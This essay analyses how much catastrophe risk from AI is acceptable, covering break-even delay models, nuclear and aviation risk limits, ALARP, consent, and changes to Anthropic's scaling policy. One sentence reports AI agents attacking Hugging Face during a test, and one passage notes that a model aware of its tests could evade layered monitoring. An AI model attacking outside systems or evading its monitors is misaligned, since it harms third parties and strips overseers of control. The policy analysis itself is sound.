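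The table uses the same reasoning as the break-even calculation. Waiting is worthwhile as long as each year reduces the risk by enough to outweigh the lives lost during that year, so the observer should accept less risk when safety improves faster. Suppose the lives lost in a year are equivalent to 1.4 percentage points of risk. The observer should then stop waiting when the risk reaches 14% if safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, but should wait until it is below 3% if research removes half.

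A more cautious version of Bostrom's model, with some aversion to gambling and less weight on the distant future, behaves the same way. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best time to launch is when it reaches about 21%. If it falls by half each year, the best time is when it reaches about 4%. So a developer who cites Bostrom to defend a 20% risk also has to argue that more time would do little to reduce it.

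Bostrom's model overstates the harm of delay because it assumes a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, which leaves people an average of 40 years to live. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.75% of the population a year. The rates differ because many people alive today are young, and most of their deaths are decades away. The lower rate is the relevant one for a delay of a few years. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, using the lower rate in the same model makes waiting worthwhile until the risk is about 6%, rather than 19%, and lengthens the best delay from eight months to several years.

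Bostrom argues that researchers can probably learn more from a month with the finished system than from a year of studying its weaker predecessors. He therefore favors moving quickly until the system exists and then pausing before full deployment, usually for months or a few years. In one scenario, the risk is 20% when the system first exists, then falls at an annual rate of 70% for the first few months, 25% for the next year, and more slowly after that. The best pause in that scenario lasts 1.3 years. This argument favors a late pause over an early halt, but it works only if the developer can study the system safely before releasing it, and the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during a test.

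People would choose different launch dates. Bostrom observes that the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so their own interests favor an earlier launch, and that an observer who gives priority to the worst-off should therefore shift toward an earlier date. Jones similarly found that people with low incomes should be more willing to gamble on much higher living standards. But self-interest doesn't always lead older people to favor an earlier launch. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom, who is 58 and worried that AI will kill him before he turns 65, called the case for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances.

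### Future generations and human control

Bostrom's calculations cover only people who already exist, and he says a full judgement would need to consider other factors. He and Jones both treat a catastrophe as the death of everyone, and neither models a future in which people survive but AI permanently makes the important decisions.

The break-even formula can include these losses. Let F stand for everything a catastrophe destroys besides present lives, measured in multiples of the present population. If F is 1, losing human control and all later generations is as bad as the death of everyone now alive. The break-even for a year's delay becomes:

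0.7% ÷ (0.5 + F)

The break-even risk falls to Greenblatt's 0.25% when F is 2.3. Someone who thinks the whole human future matters only a little more than twice as much as the lives of the present generation should therefore accept roughly his limit. At an F of 100, the break-even risk is 0.007%, or about 1 in 14,000, and it keeps falling as F grows. People who think humanity could last for millions of years, and that those later lives count fully, may put F in the millions.

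Jones's model gives a similar result if AI does not reduce the death rate. With much less discounting of the future, the largest acceptable risk for infinite consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1% when γ is 2, and from 2.6% to 0.9% when γ is 3. With no effective discounting, the largest acceptable risk falls to zero.

The result reverses if AI also halves the death rate. The acceptable risk then rises above 90%, because every later generation would benefit from the longer lives as well. Jones gives the example of a world where the number of births each year stays the same and everyone lives twice as long. The population doubles, and a planner who adds up everyone's well-being would accept a 50% risk of extinction to achieve this. But the argument again assumes that the choice is between now and never. If society waits ten years for safer AI, nearly all of those future generations still get their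 longer lives, so concern for them is a very weak reason to hurry, even though it is a strong reason to want the technology eventually.

A better reason to hurry is that waiting leaves humanity exposed to other existential risks, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, which a safe superintelligence might help to prevent. If these risks total 0.1% a year, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk from AI by at least 0.1 percentage points, however large F is. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes that accepting a risk of a few percent from AI could fairly easily be a rational gamble for humanity, but warns that any such figure is very speculative. Whether the observer should accept 0.01% or 3% on behalf of future generations depends heavily on how dangerous the world would be without advanced AI, which is about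 as hard to estimate as the danger from AI itself.

Human control is even harder to value. Some people would be content under AI systems that kept them healthy and rich, while others would consider the end of self-government nearly as bad as death. Since Greenblatt expected more than half of humanity to survive a typical catastrophe, this disagreement affects a large part of the total loss.

### Limits from aviation, nuclear power and the atomic bomb

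Other industries have long had to decide how safe is safe enough. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) traces the question to Chauncey Starr. He was an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and later on commercial nuclear power.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) collected some of the limits that regulators now use. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour, or about three in a million a year for an airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year. The British nuclear regulator calls a member of the public's risk of death "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per year of a plant's operation and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. In many industries, companies whose risk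 falls between two such levels must keep reducing it until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

Spread over ten years, Greenblatt's 0.25% is about 0.025% a year. If a catastrophe kills half of humanity, each person's yearly risk of death is then about 1.25 in 10,000, slightly above the level that the British regulator calls unacceptable. On the same assumption, a developer that imposed a 5% risk of catastrophe every year would expose each person to 250 times that level.

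The comparison with reactors is imperfect. Refusing to license a reactor rarely leads to many deaths, because there are other ways to generate electricity, but refusing to build AI might lead to a great many. That is a reason to allow AI more risk. There is also a reason to allow it less. After a reactor accident, survivors can investigate and improve the next design, and regulators can tolerate a known rate of such accidents, but neither is possible with extinction.

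In 2025 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, proposed a limit in the spirit of the nuclear rules, asking AI companies to prove that they could bring the yearly risk of losing control below one in a hundred million. Over ten years that is one in ten million, which is 25,000 times stricter than Greenblatt's limit. Present lives alone can't justify Russell's limit, because a risk of one in a hundred million corresponds to about 80 expected deaths a year in today's population, while a year without life-saving AI could mean tens of millions of deaths. At that level of risk, an observer would need to put F at around 700,000 for a year's delay to be worth it. The limit makes more sense to someone who gives future generations close to full weight, doubts that AI would save so many lives, or thinks a company has no right to impose more risk than that on people who haven't agreed to it.

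The closest historical precedent is the fear that the first atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere and destroy all life. Arthur Compton, who led the Manhattan Project's work in Chicago, is the usual source for a limit of about three in a million, above which he would not have gone ahead. Greenblatt's 0.25% is more than 800 times higher. Compton's limit comes from an interview published in 1959, so it is better evidence of what he later considered reasonable than of a rule anyone applied during the war. It is still striking, because Compton believed he was racing Nazi Germany to the bomb and had as strong a competitive reason to continue as any AI company has now.

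Compton also had an advantage that AI developers lack, because physicists could calculate from known laws how fast a fireball would lose energy and show that the reaction would die out. Nobody has a comparable theory of what a superintelligent system would do. A limit of three in a million is useful when someone can calculate a risk that small. Nobody can currently do that for AI, so the limit would work as a ban.

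### What people would accept

Surveys offer little help in setting the limit because they usually ask what risk people expect, not what risk they would accept. A researcher who tells AI Impacts that the chance of extinction is 10% might find that tolerable or outrageous. The polls of the public and of students that Kestin and Soares used for comparison asked whether reducing the risk should be a global priority, so they don't give an acceptable level either. No well-established survey seems to ask a representative public what chance of extinction it would accept in exchange for the benefits of AI. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest acceptable chance the "Faust parameter", and a LessWrong post, *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs. growth*, treats Jones's cutoffs as estimates of it.

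Indirect evidence comes from how people trade money against small risks to their own lives. Jones's value for a year of life rests on studies that value an American life at about $10 million, which means a typical person wants roughly $1,000 to accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of death. This rate probably doesn't hold for large risks. Few people would take a coin flip that doubled their remaining years on heads and killed them on tails, as Bostrom remarks, even with $10,000 added to the prize.

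He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. Relatives and others who answered on their behalf consistently underestimated the patients' reluctance to trade away time. An observer who assumes that the old have little to lose from a gamble could make the same mistake.

A useful survey would have to specify the benefits, the period, and whether the alternative was a delay or no AI at all. The choice of alternative alone can change the reasonable answer from around 1% to around 30%.

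### Should the limit decide, or only inform?

Even if everyone agreed on a limit, somebody would still have to estimate the risk and compare it with that limit. In a paper written at the Centre for the Governance of AI, Koessler and colleagues say they think risk estimates are too unreliable for a limit to decide automatically what a company does. They want companies to set risk thresholds, use these to choose capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding what to train or release. They would also let risk thresholds inform those decisions directly, but only as one consideration among several.

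Suppose a company decides that its model may add no more than 0.01% to the chance of a catastrophic biological attack. It would map the steps from a model's advice to a released weapon, estimate how much a given level of ability adds at each step, and find the level at which the total passes 0.01%. That level becomes the capability threshold, which the company can test for. Without the original limit on risk, nobody can tell whether the threshold is too strict or too lax. Companies have mostly not set such a limit. In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave one company's framework a score of 7% for setting a risk tolerance.

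Koessler and colleagues see the main advantage of a risk threshold as its direct focus on harm to society, rather than on a stand-in such as a model's abilities, which can bring a company's conduct closer to what the public cares about. It also helps to set the threshold in advance, because a company that has already trained an expensive model has a strong incentive to find the risk acceptable. But a fixed limit also gives the company an incentive to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest that companies bring in outside assessors and assign each stage of an attack to different people, so that no single assessor can steer the result.

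Their caution makes sense when the estimate is near the limit. If a company's limit is 0.25% and its experts' estimates run from 0.1% to 0.5%, a mechanical rule would let whoever chose the experts decide. Their caution is less convincing when the gap is large. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade is at least 40 times Greenblatt's limit and seven times the more permissive break-even of 1.4%. Even if his estimate were several times too high, the risk would still be above both. The main dispute would then be whether a delay could reduce the risk quickly enough. If the risk is 10%, a year's delay has to bring it below 8.6% to be worthwhile when counting only present lives. Anyone who also gives weight to the future should accept a smaller reduction.

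Letting a limit only inform a company's decisions is also dangerous, because competing considerations, such as revenue and rivals' progress, are strongest just when the limit would require the company to stop. Koessler and colleagues mention a compromise in which a company that crosses the limit must notify a regulator, who may have the power to veto the company's decision. Crossing the limit would then prompt a decision by the regulator, who has less to lose than the company if development stops.

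### The consent objection

Bostrom's comparison with surgery leaves out the patient's consent. A surgeon who operated on an unwilling patient could not defend himself by showing that the operation had raised the patient's life expectancy. By the same reasoning, an AI company may not risk everyone's lives just because the odds are good, and looking for an acceptable percentage seems misguided. Koessler and colleagues list the consent of the affected people as a way to decide whether a risk is acceptable, separate from any numerical threshold.

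Bostrom doesn't discuss consent at length, but his argument that there is no risk-free baseline suggests a reply. People with fatal diseases haven't consented to a delay that deprives them of a cure. A rule against exposing anyone to a risk of death without permission would forbid both launching AI and postponing it, so it can't guide the choice between them.

This reply works against a demand for unanimous consent, but it doesn't show that the choice belongs to a company. The two options also differ in ways that matter to most people, though perhaps not to a strict utilitarian. A company that causes a catastrophe has killed people, which is different from failing to save them from diseases it did not create. A delay also leaves the decision open, since the public can go ahead a year later if it regrets waiting, but no one can take back a launch that has gone wrong.

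Societies already set limits on risks that individuals can't each approve. People living near a nuclear reactor don't sign consent forms, but an elected government appoints the regulator, which sets the limit and can consult the public first, as the American nuclear regulator has done. Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate bodies to define limits for AI too. On this view, the consent objection is more about who chooses the limit than how high it is. The old and the sick may reasonably want a higher limit than the young and the comfortable, and a company has no mandate to settle that kind of political conflict.

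A national regulator would only partly solve the problem. Most of the leading developers are American, and the United States has about 4% of the world's population. The other 96% would bear the same risk without a vote on the limit, as would everyone not yet born.

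## Comparing a halt with cheaper safety measures

Under a limit on risk, whether a developer has to stop depends only on its estimated risk, not on how long it would take to reduce that risk. If the limit is 1%, a developer at 1.1% has to stop even if removing the extra 0.1 percentage points would take ten years, while a developer at 0.9% can go ahead even if another week of work would halve the risk.

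The other approach compares each safety measure with its cost. A developer starts with the measure that removes the most risk for its cost, moves on to the next best, and continues as long as each one does more good than harm. In symbols, it chooses the amount of safety effort, x, that makes this total as small as possible:

L × r(x) + c(x)

If a developer puts effort x into safety measures, c(x) is the cost of that effort, r(x) is the probability of a catastrophe after it, and L is the loss from a catastrophe. The developer should stop adding measures once the next one would cost more than the expected loss it removes.

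This rule sets no upper limit on the risk, so if the last worthwhile measure leaves a risk of 8%, the developer goes ahead. The rule also assumes that somebody will build the system eventually. Jones's now-or-never cutoffs address the separate question of whether an 8% risk is better than doing without advanced AI forever.

### A worked example

In an example with invented figures, a developer's next system carries a 10% risk of catastrophe. A month of extra testing and security work would cut the risk to 6.7%, and a further three months would cut it to 3.3%. After that, only a three-year halt would bring it down to 0.25%, Greenblatt's standard.

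The first measure removes 3.3 percentage points of risk in a month, the second removes about 1.1 points a month, and the halt removes about one point a year. To break even, a year's delay must remove 1.4 points if all present deaths count, or 0.4 points if only deaths under 50 count. The halt therefore meets only the lower threshold.

The totals in the last two columns show the same thing. Each is the expected deaths from a catastrophe plus the deaths that AI would have prevented if it had arrived sooner. They are based on a population of 8 billion, half of whom would die in a catastrophe.

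| Developer goes ahead after | Total delay | Remaining risk | Expected deaths, counting all ages | Expected deaths, counting only under-50s for delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No measures | None | 10% | 400 million | 400 million |
| First measure | 1 month | 6.7% | 273 million | 269 million |
| Second measure | 4 months | 3.3% | 151 million | 137 million |
| Halt | 3 years 4 months | 0.25% | 197 million | 63 million |

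Giving the future even a little weight also changes the answer. If the loss of human control and of later generations matters a fifth as much as the lives of everyone now alive, the halt passes the test even with all present deaths counted. With much more weight on the future, almost any sacrifice passes. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley object that democratic governments cannot base policy on an argument that requires extreme sacrifices from the present generation. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

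The case against the halt also depends on the cheaper measures working as well as the developer expects. If they leave a risk above about 4.5% instead of 3.3%, the halt removes more than 1.4 percentage points a year and passes the test even with all present deaths counted. Nobody can currently estimate the risk from AI precisely enough to tell 3.3% from 4.5%. The halt's benefit is just as uncertain, and if three years of work reduced the risk only to 2.5%, the halt would fail both tests.

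A developer could also halt for less than three years. Suppose the risk falls by the same fraction each year, from 3.3% to 1.4%, then to 0.6% and 0.25%. The first year removes 1.9 points, which is worth the delay even with all present deaths counted, but the second removes only 0.8. The best halt lasts about ten months if all present deaths are counted, and a little over two years if only deaths under 50 are. So a three-year halt can fail the test even when a shorter one would be worthwhile.

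### What the cheap measures are

The cheaper measures mostly fall into four groups. A company can assign more staff to safety, as Anthropic has done by transferring some employees. It can improve security to make a model's weights harder to steal. It can have people or other AI systems monitor its models for suspicious behavior. It can also wait before using a new model in its own research, and Anthropic has introduced a 14-day waiting period. The wait gives testers time to look for hidden problems before the model helps build its successor.

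A two-week delay is small compared with its possible benefit. Counting all present deaths, a 14-day delay breaks even if it lowers the risk by about 0.05 percentage points, or one chance in 1,900. The technology may arrive less than 14 days late, since the company can do other work in the meantime.

Much less is publicly known about the other costs. Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment primer quotes Anthropic as saying that its security, red-teaming and interpretability teams, among others, had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to prepare for its next safety level. (Red teams try to break a model's safeguards, and interpretability researchers study what happens inside it.) That shows the measures need many skilled people, but not how much they cost or how much they slow other work.

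The burden of a safety measure probably rises steeply as a company takes the measure further. Companies can manage basic security, but protection against the most capable states might cripple their productivity. Greenblatt also thought a company was less likely to be able to bear the monitoring and restrictions needed for a tenfold reduction in risk than those needed for a fourfold one.

Combining several modest safeguards may be cheaper than perfecting one. An essay on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog proposes using many largely independent ways to catch a misaligned model, including inspecting its internal workings, trying to provoke bad behavior, and monitoring it soon after release. The essay claims that, even without further breakthroughs, this approach could almost eliminate the risk that developers unwittingly let a misaligned AI at about the level of a human expert cause severe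 harm.

If safeguards fail independently, three that each miss 20% of dangerous behavior would together miss only 0.8%. But if the same trick defeats all three, together they would still miss 20%. A model that knows how its developer tests it might find such a trick. The essay's claim also does not extend to systems far more capable than human experts.

Some plans also need many things to go right. *We need breadth first AI safety plans*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists eight conditions that Google's April 2025 safety plan relies on and argues that the plan fails if any one of them is false. If each condition independently had a 90% chance of being true, there would be a 43% chance that all eight were true. The post argues that a halt would depend on fewer conditions. A halt would still depend on some, such as the extra time being used well.

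### How much spending is justified?

A society can also spend money on safety without delaying AI. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumed that AI will arrive and calculated how much income people should give up to make it safer. His model has the same stopping condition as the cost test. People should keep spending until another dollar on safety is worth no more to them than another dollar of consumption. This gives:

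s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here s is the share of income spent on safety, δ is the risk, and η is the effectiveness of the spending, meaning the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. V is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. It is around 180 if an American life is valued at the usual $10 million and consumption is about $56,000 a year. With a risk of 1% and an effectiveness of 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8%. Spending nearly 2% of national income on safety can therefore be justified even if it does very little to lower the risk.

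In his full model, Jones assumed that AI carries a one-time extinction risk of 1% over the next ten years and that spending could remove at most half of it. He also assumed that spending a full year's national income would remove half of that removable part. He put no value on future generations in the basic case.

| Assumptions | Best yearly spending, share of GDP | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
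| Basic case | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Risk starts at 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Risk starts at 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's income removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5% | 0.56% |

A society that spent the optimal amount would still exceed a 0.25% risk limit in all of these cases. In the basic case, even unlimited spending would leave a risk of 0.5%. Someone who insists on 0.25% would have to find a more effective way to spend the money or delay the technology, an option Jones's model doesn't include.

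Jones also ran 10 million simulations in which he varied the assumptions. The best spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year, and it was at least 1% in about 65% of the simulations. In 33.1% of them, the best amount was nothing, because the risk was low, the spending was ineffective, or both. In the basic case, for example, the best amount would be nothing if the risk started at 0.1% instead of 1%.

These results depend on guesses about how much spending improves safety, for which there is almost no data. But present spending is so far below Jones's estimates that a more cautious guess would often still support a large increase. Jones told Gilson (2026) that the right figure is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". One percent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year. It is unclear whether safety research could use that much money well soon, because training people and building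 secure facilities take time.

### Plans sorted by how much delay they allow

A three-year halt would be very costly for a company with a six-month lead over its competitors, but might be affordable for governments that had agreed to slow down together. Greenblatt and five co-authors considered a range of such situations in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, summarizes its five options, which run roughly as follows from the least delay to the most:

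- Plan D: race to superintelligence, with almost no delay for safety.
- Plan C: use the leading developer's head start for safety work, then go ahead.
- Plan B: sabotage rival projects, especially China's, to gain extra time.
- Plan A: agree with China to slow down, so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.
- Plan S: shut down development altogether.

In the worked example, a developer following Plan D might refuse even the one-month measure. A Plan C developer with a six-month lead could take both shorter measures but not the three-year halt. Plan A would leave time for all three. Mowshowitz thinks the world is mostly still on Plan D, where developers can rely on each other only for measures that take almost no time.

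A slowdown may also do less harm than the worked example assumes, because existing models would remain available during a halt. The example treats every year without the new system as a year without any of AI's medical benefits. According to Rodriguez and Cox, even AI frozen at today's abilities would, over 20 years, transform the world about as much as the internet did. Plan A would pause in the mid-2030s, once AI outperforms top human experts. If the AI available during a halt could prevent half of the deaths that the new system would, the break-even would fall from 1.4 points a year to 0.7, which the halt in the example would meet.

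Even Plan A leaves a risk far above any limit set by the safety rules in the previous section. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its co-authors, puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% if the world follows it. Rodriguez and Cox report that he compares this to Russian roulette with everyone's lives but considers every alternative worse. This follows the cost test, since he recommends the best available option even though its risk is about 60 times Greenblatt's limit. Kokotajlo and his co-authors think a total shutdown, Plan S, would be unstable and hard to get support for, so they do not recommend it.

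They also estimate only a 5% to 20% chance that Plan A or something like it will happen. Greenblatt still thinks it is worth pushing for, partly because he expects an incomplete version to do some good.

### "As low as reasonably practicable"

British safety law combines a cost test with an upper limit. Employers must keep risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The meaning of "reasonably practicable" comes from Edwards v National Coal Board, a 1949 case about whether a mine owner had to secure the roof and sides of an underground road.

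The Court of Appeal ruled that an owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. The owner can refuse a measure only if there is a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice. *ALARP "at a glance"*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, quotes the judgment.

This differs from the ordinary cost test, which rejects a measure as soon as its cost exceeds its benefit. HSE also gives cost less weight as the risk grows. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which deals with major industrial accidents, uses the same kind of upper and lower risk levels as the nuclear regulator and applies the cost test only between them.

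ALARP would reverse the result of the worked example. If we count all present deaths, the three-year halt causes 168 million deaths through delay and prevents 122 million in expectation. The deaths it causes are about 1.4 times those it prevents, which is not a gross disproportion, so the developer would have to halt. The upper limit would also require a halt. A 3.3% risk of a catastrophe that kills half of humanity gives each person a 1.65% chance of dying. If the danger fell within a single year, that would be 165 times the level that the British nuclear regulator calls unacceptable for the public.

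It is less clear that ALARP should apply to existential risk. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* reports that people who commented on a draft accepted its decision-making framework as universally applicable. But according to HSE's guidance on nuclear risk, other industries don't all use the same limits, because their hazards differ and people accept some more readily than others. The framework could therefore suit AI even if the nuclear industry's risk limits don't.

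The main difficulty is who bears the loss. A mine owner who spends too much on roof supports loses money, so it seems fair to favor the miners. A halt in AI development would also cost the company money, but the largest loss in the example is the deaths of people who might have lived with better medicine. Requiring a gross disproportion would count a life lost to delay as worth less than a life lost to AI. Some people would defend this on the grounds that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one, but the mining case doesn't show whether they are right.

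ALARP fits the cheaper measures much better, because the company pays for salaries, security and computing power for monitoring, and the people protected are mostly outsiders. A document from UKOPA (2025), a British association of pipeline operators, reproduces HSE's instruction to subtract a company's own benefits from the cost of a measure before making the comparison. If monitoring also made an AI product more reliable, the company could count only the remaining expense as a sacrifice.

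ALARP is also useful because the company has to show why it rejected a measure. Now, outsiders who want an AI company to adopt a safeguard usually have to show that the danger is real, even though the company has most of the evidence. Under ALARP, the company would have to produce its own estimate of the risk and the cost.

But somebody would have to check that estimate beforehand. As SHP's *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk* points out, Edwards was a personal-injury claim, so the court was looking back at a particular accident. There might be no court left to look back at an existential catastrophe.

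### Do strict limits crowd out cheap measures?

Someone who expects companies to ignore a 0.25% risk limit might prefer not to spend time campaigning for it. Partial progress doesn't count under a stop-or-go limit. A developer that reduced its risk from 10% to 3.3% would have removed two-thirds of the risk but would still be over the limit.

Researchers' time is also limited. Greenblatt worried that some of them were building safety-case tests that would not change anyone's actions even if the results showed danger. They could instead look for better safeguards or gather evidence that would persuade others of the risk.

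There is some evidence that stop-or-go commitments can increase a company's investment in safety measures short of a halt. Anthropic hired more people to work on safeguards because it had committed to have them in place before its models reached the next capability threshold.

This evidence comes only from Anthropic's description of itself, and the target was a set of safeguards that the company believed it could build in time. A limit of 0.25% might not motivate a company that considers it unreachable. Crowding out therefore seems most likely when there are no reachable targets on the way to a distant limit.

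The objection also assumes that companies would adopt the cheap measures if people stopped asking for a halt. *The current bottleneck is political will*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes this. It argues that most of the best practices are basic ideas available from the start, and that companies under competitive pressure don't seem to adopt them without enforcement. If so, the push for strict limits isn't holding the cheap measures back, and abandoning it would gain little.

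### Do cheap measures excuse an intolerable risk?

The opposite worry is that a company will cite its safeguards as a reason to continue. After four months, the developer in the example can truthfully say it has cut the risk by two-thirds, but the remaining 3.3% is still 13 times Greenblatt's limit. People who would refuse to board an aircraft with a 3.3% chance of crashing may find that figure reassuring here because they are used to hearing estimates of 50%.

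In *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI*, Karnofsky described four kinds of helpful work: alignment research, standards and monitoring, careful AI projects, and information security. He argued that any of them can improve the odds, and that working on them was about as much of a "plan" as people needed for the time being. That is reasonable advice for someone choosing a career or making a donation, but it doesn't specify when a company should stop. A company deciding whether to train a more dangerous model also needs to know what it will do if all four leave the risk too high.

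A company that applies the cost test to itself can also end the list early. It can count lost revenue and lost ground to competitors against a delay, but most of the people a catastrophe would kill are neither its customers nor its shareholders, so it may give their deaths too little weight. It also chooses the estimates. In the example, a developer that mistakenly believed its cheap measures had reduced the risk to 3.3%, when the true figure was 6%, would reject a worthwhile halt.

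An upper limit guards against this if the company sets it before it knows the results and someone else checks the estimate. Without a limit, outsiders can still ask whether the company has taken any of the cheaper safety measures. A developer that has taken none of them can't reject the halt as not worthwhile, because a three-year halt that cut the risk from 10% to 0.25% would remove 3.25 percentage points a year, more than twice the break-even rate with all present deaths counted.

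## Reading what the companies have promised

A limit on risk restrains a company only if the company has promised to respect it. Frontier developers have made many commitments to slow down or stop, ranging from detailed policies to a few words in brackets in an essay. Six questions help readers compare these commitments.

1. What triggers the commitment? It could be a test result, a risk estimate, a competitor's behavior or a change in what the company's leaders believe.
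2. Is the trigger a number? Outsiders can check a figure more easily than a phrase such as "unacceptable risk".
3. Who decides whether the company has reached the trigger?
4. How far up the ladder of restraint does the company promise to go: a withheld release, a delayed run, a full pause or a halt?
5. Is there an exit clause, and what would allow the company to use it?
6. Who can amend the commitment?

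One weak term can undo an otherwise strong promise. For example, a promise to halt at a 1% risk means little if the board can raise the limit to 5% a week before the company reaches 1%.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made the clearest early promise in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy defined "AI Safety Levels", which set stricter safeguards for more capable models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. This was close to a promise to halt, because the pause would have lasted until the safeguards were ready.

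Anthropic's 2023 exit clause was narrow. The company could imagine loosening its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and it would have consulted governments first.

In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 2.0. The change log, reprinted in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), describes the new text as more flexible while keeping "our commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". But a footnote in version 2.0 widened the exit clause, which had previously required something like a rogue state and an imminent catastrophe. The footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another frontier developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection and so posed a serious risk to the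 world. Anthropic reasoned that its own marginal risk would then be small. It would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

Two smaller changes by Anthropic show that a company that can amend its own promises can relax a requirement when it is struggling to meet it or will soon have to. In the first year of its policy, Anthropic completed one round of tests three days late. It then extended the interval between rounds from three months to six, explaining that the shorter interval had led to rushed work. In May 2025, according to its policy page, it stopped requiring its next security standard to protect against sophisticated insiders, eight days before it put that standard into effect for a new model. Anthropic published both changes and may have had good reasons for them.

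### The February 2026 rewrite

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its main reason was that if one developer paused alone, the least careful developers could end up in the lead.

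For AI that can automate AI research, the industry-wide recommendation is much more demanding than Anthropic's own plan. Anthropic plans to run ambitious security projects, log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for problems, assess its models' alignment, improve its testing of safeguards, and publish the results. Under the industry-wide recommendation, a developer should make a strong argument that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe themselves, and that neither even the most capable states nor any insider, including the chief executive, could use or steal them to cause one. This is similar to a high-assurance safety case, although Anthropic expects it to require roughly security level 4, one level below what Greenblatt thought necessary.

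Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances, which it sets out in an appendix. There are three scenarios.

| Scenario | Conditions | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has built or will imminently build a "highly capable" model, and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model" | To require a strong argument that "catastrophic risk is contained", and to delay as needed until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead" |
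| Competitors have strong safety measures | It has "strong evidence" that all competitors with such models, now or soon, can make strong arguments that the risk is contained | To match or exceed their overall reduction in risk, and to delay until it can |
| General upleveling | It has "strong evidence" that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make "a significant effort" to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

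When Anthropic is in the lead, its obligation to delay lasts only while that lead is significant, and delaying shrinks the lead. Suppose the company is six months ahead and considers anything under three months insignificant. If its nearest competitor keeps going at the same speed, the obligation expires after three months, whether or not the model is safer. The promise could therefore produce a delayed run or even a pause, but not a halt. Anthropic also needs clear evidence of its lead before the obligation begins, so it doesn't have to delay if it doesn't know how far behind its competitors are.

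The promise to match careful competitors could last much longer, since it has no such time limit. But it applies only if every relevant competitor can make a strong safety argument.

Neither promise to delay applies if Anthropic is in a close race and at least one competitor is careless. This may well be the normal situation, since Amodei wrote in November that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

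### Later amendments

Anthropic amended the policy four more times by July. In April, after readers asked for clarification, it added that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) goes slightly further. It states that the company "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" even outside the listed scenarios, but this wording still allows Anthropic to decide against a pause every time.

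Under another April amendment, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose Anthropic's board, can request an external review of a Risk Report and must approve the choice of reviewers. In May Anthropic rewrote its threshold for AI that helps create new biological and chemical weapons. The old threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" teams create weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. The new one covers weapons about as damaging as COVID-19 or worse, but only if the AI can stand in for one of the world's few leading specialists. Because one condition is now easier to meet and the other harder, the new threshold is not simply stricter or looser.

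The threshold for automated AI research matters most for a halt, because Anthropic uses it to define a "highly capable" model. In version 3.0, a model reached the threshold if it could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Under version 3.4, Anthropic reaches it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic would also reach it if it were to "observe or expect" AI progress at twice the usual rate, provided that automation is a plausible cause and the trend seems likely to speed up further.

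Doubling the rate of progress squares the yearly gain. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. At twice that rate, one year would bring two years' progress, or an 81-fold gain.

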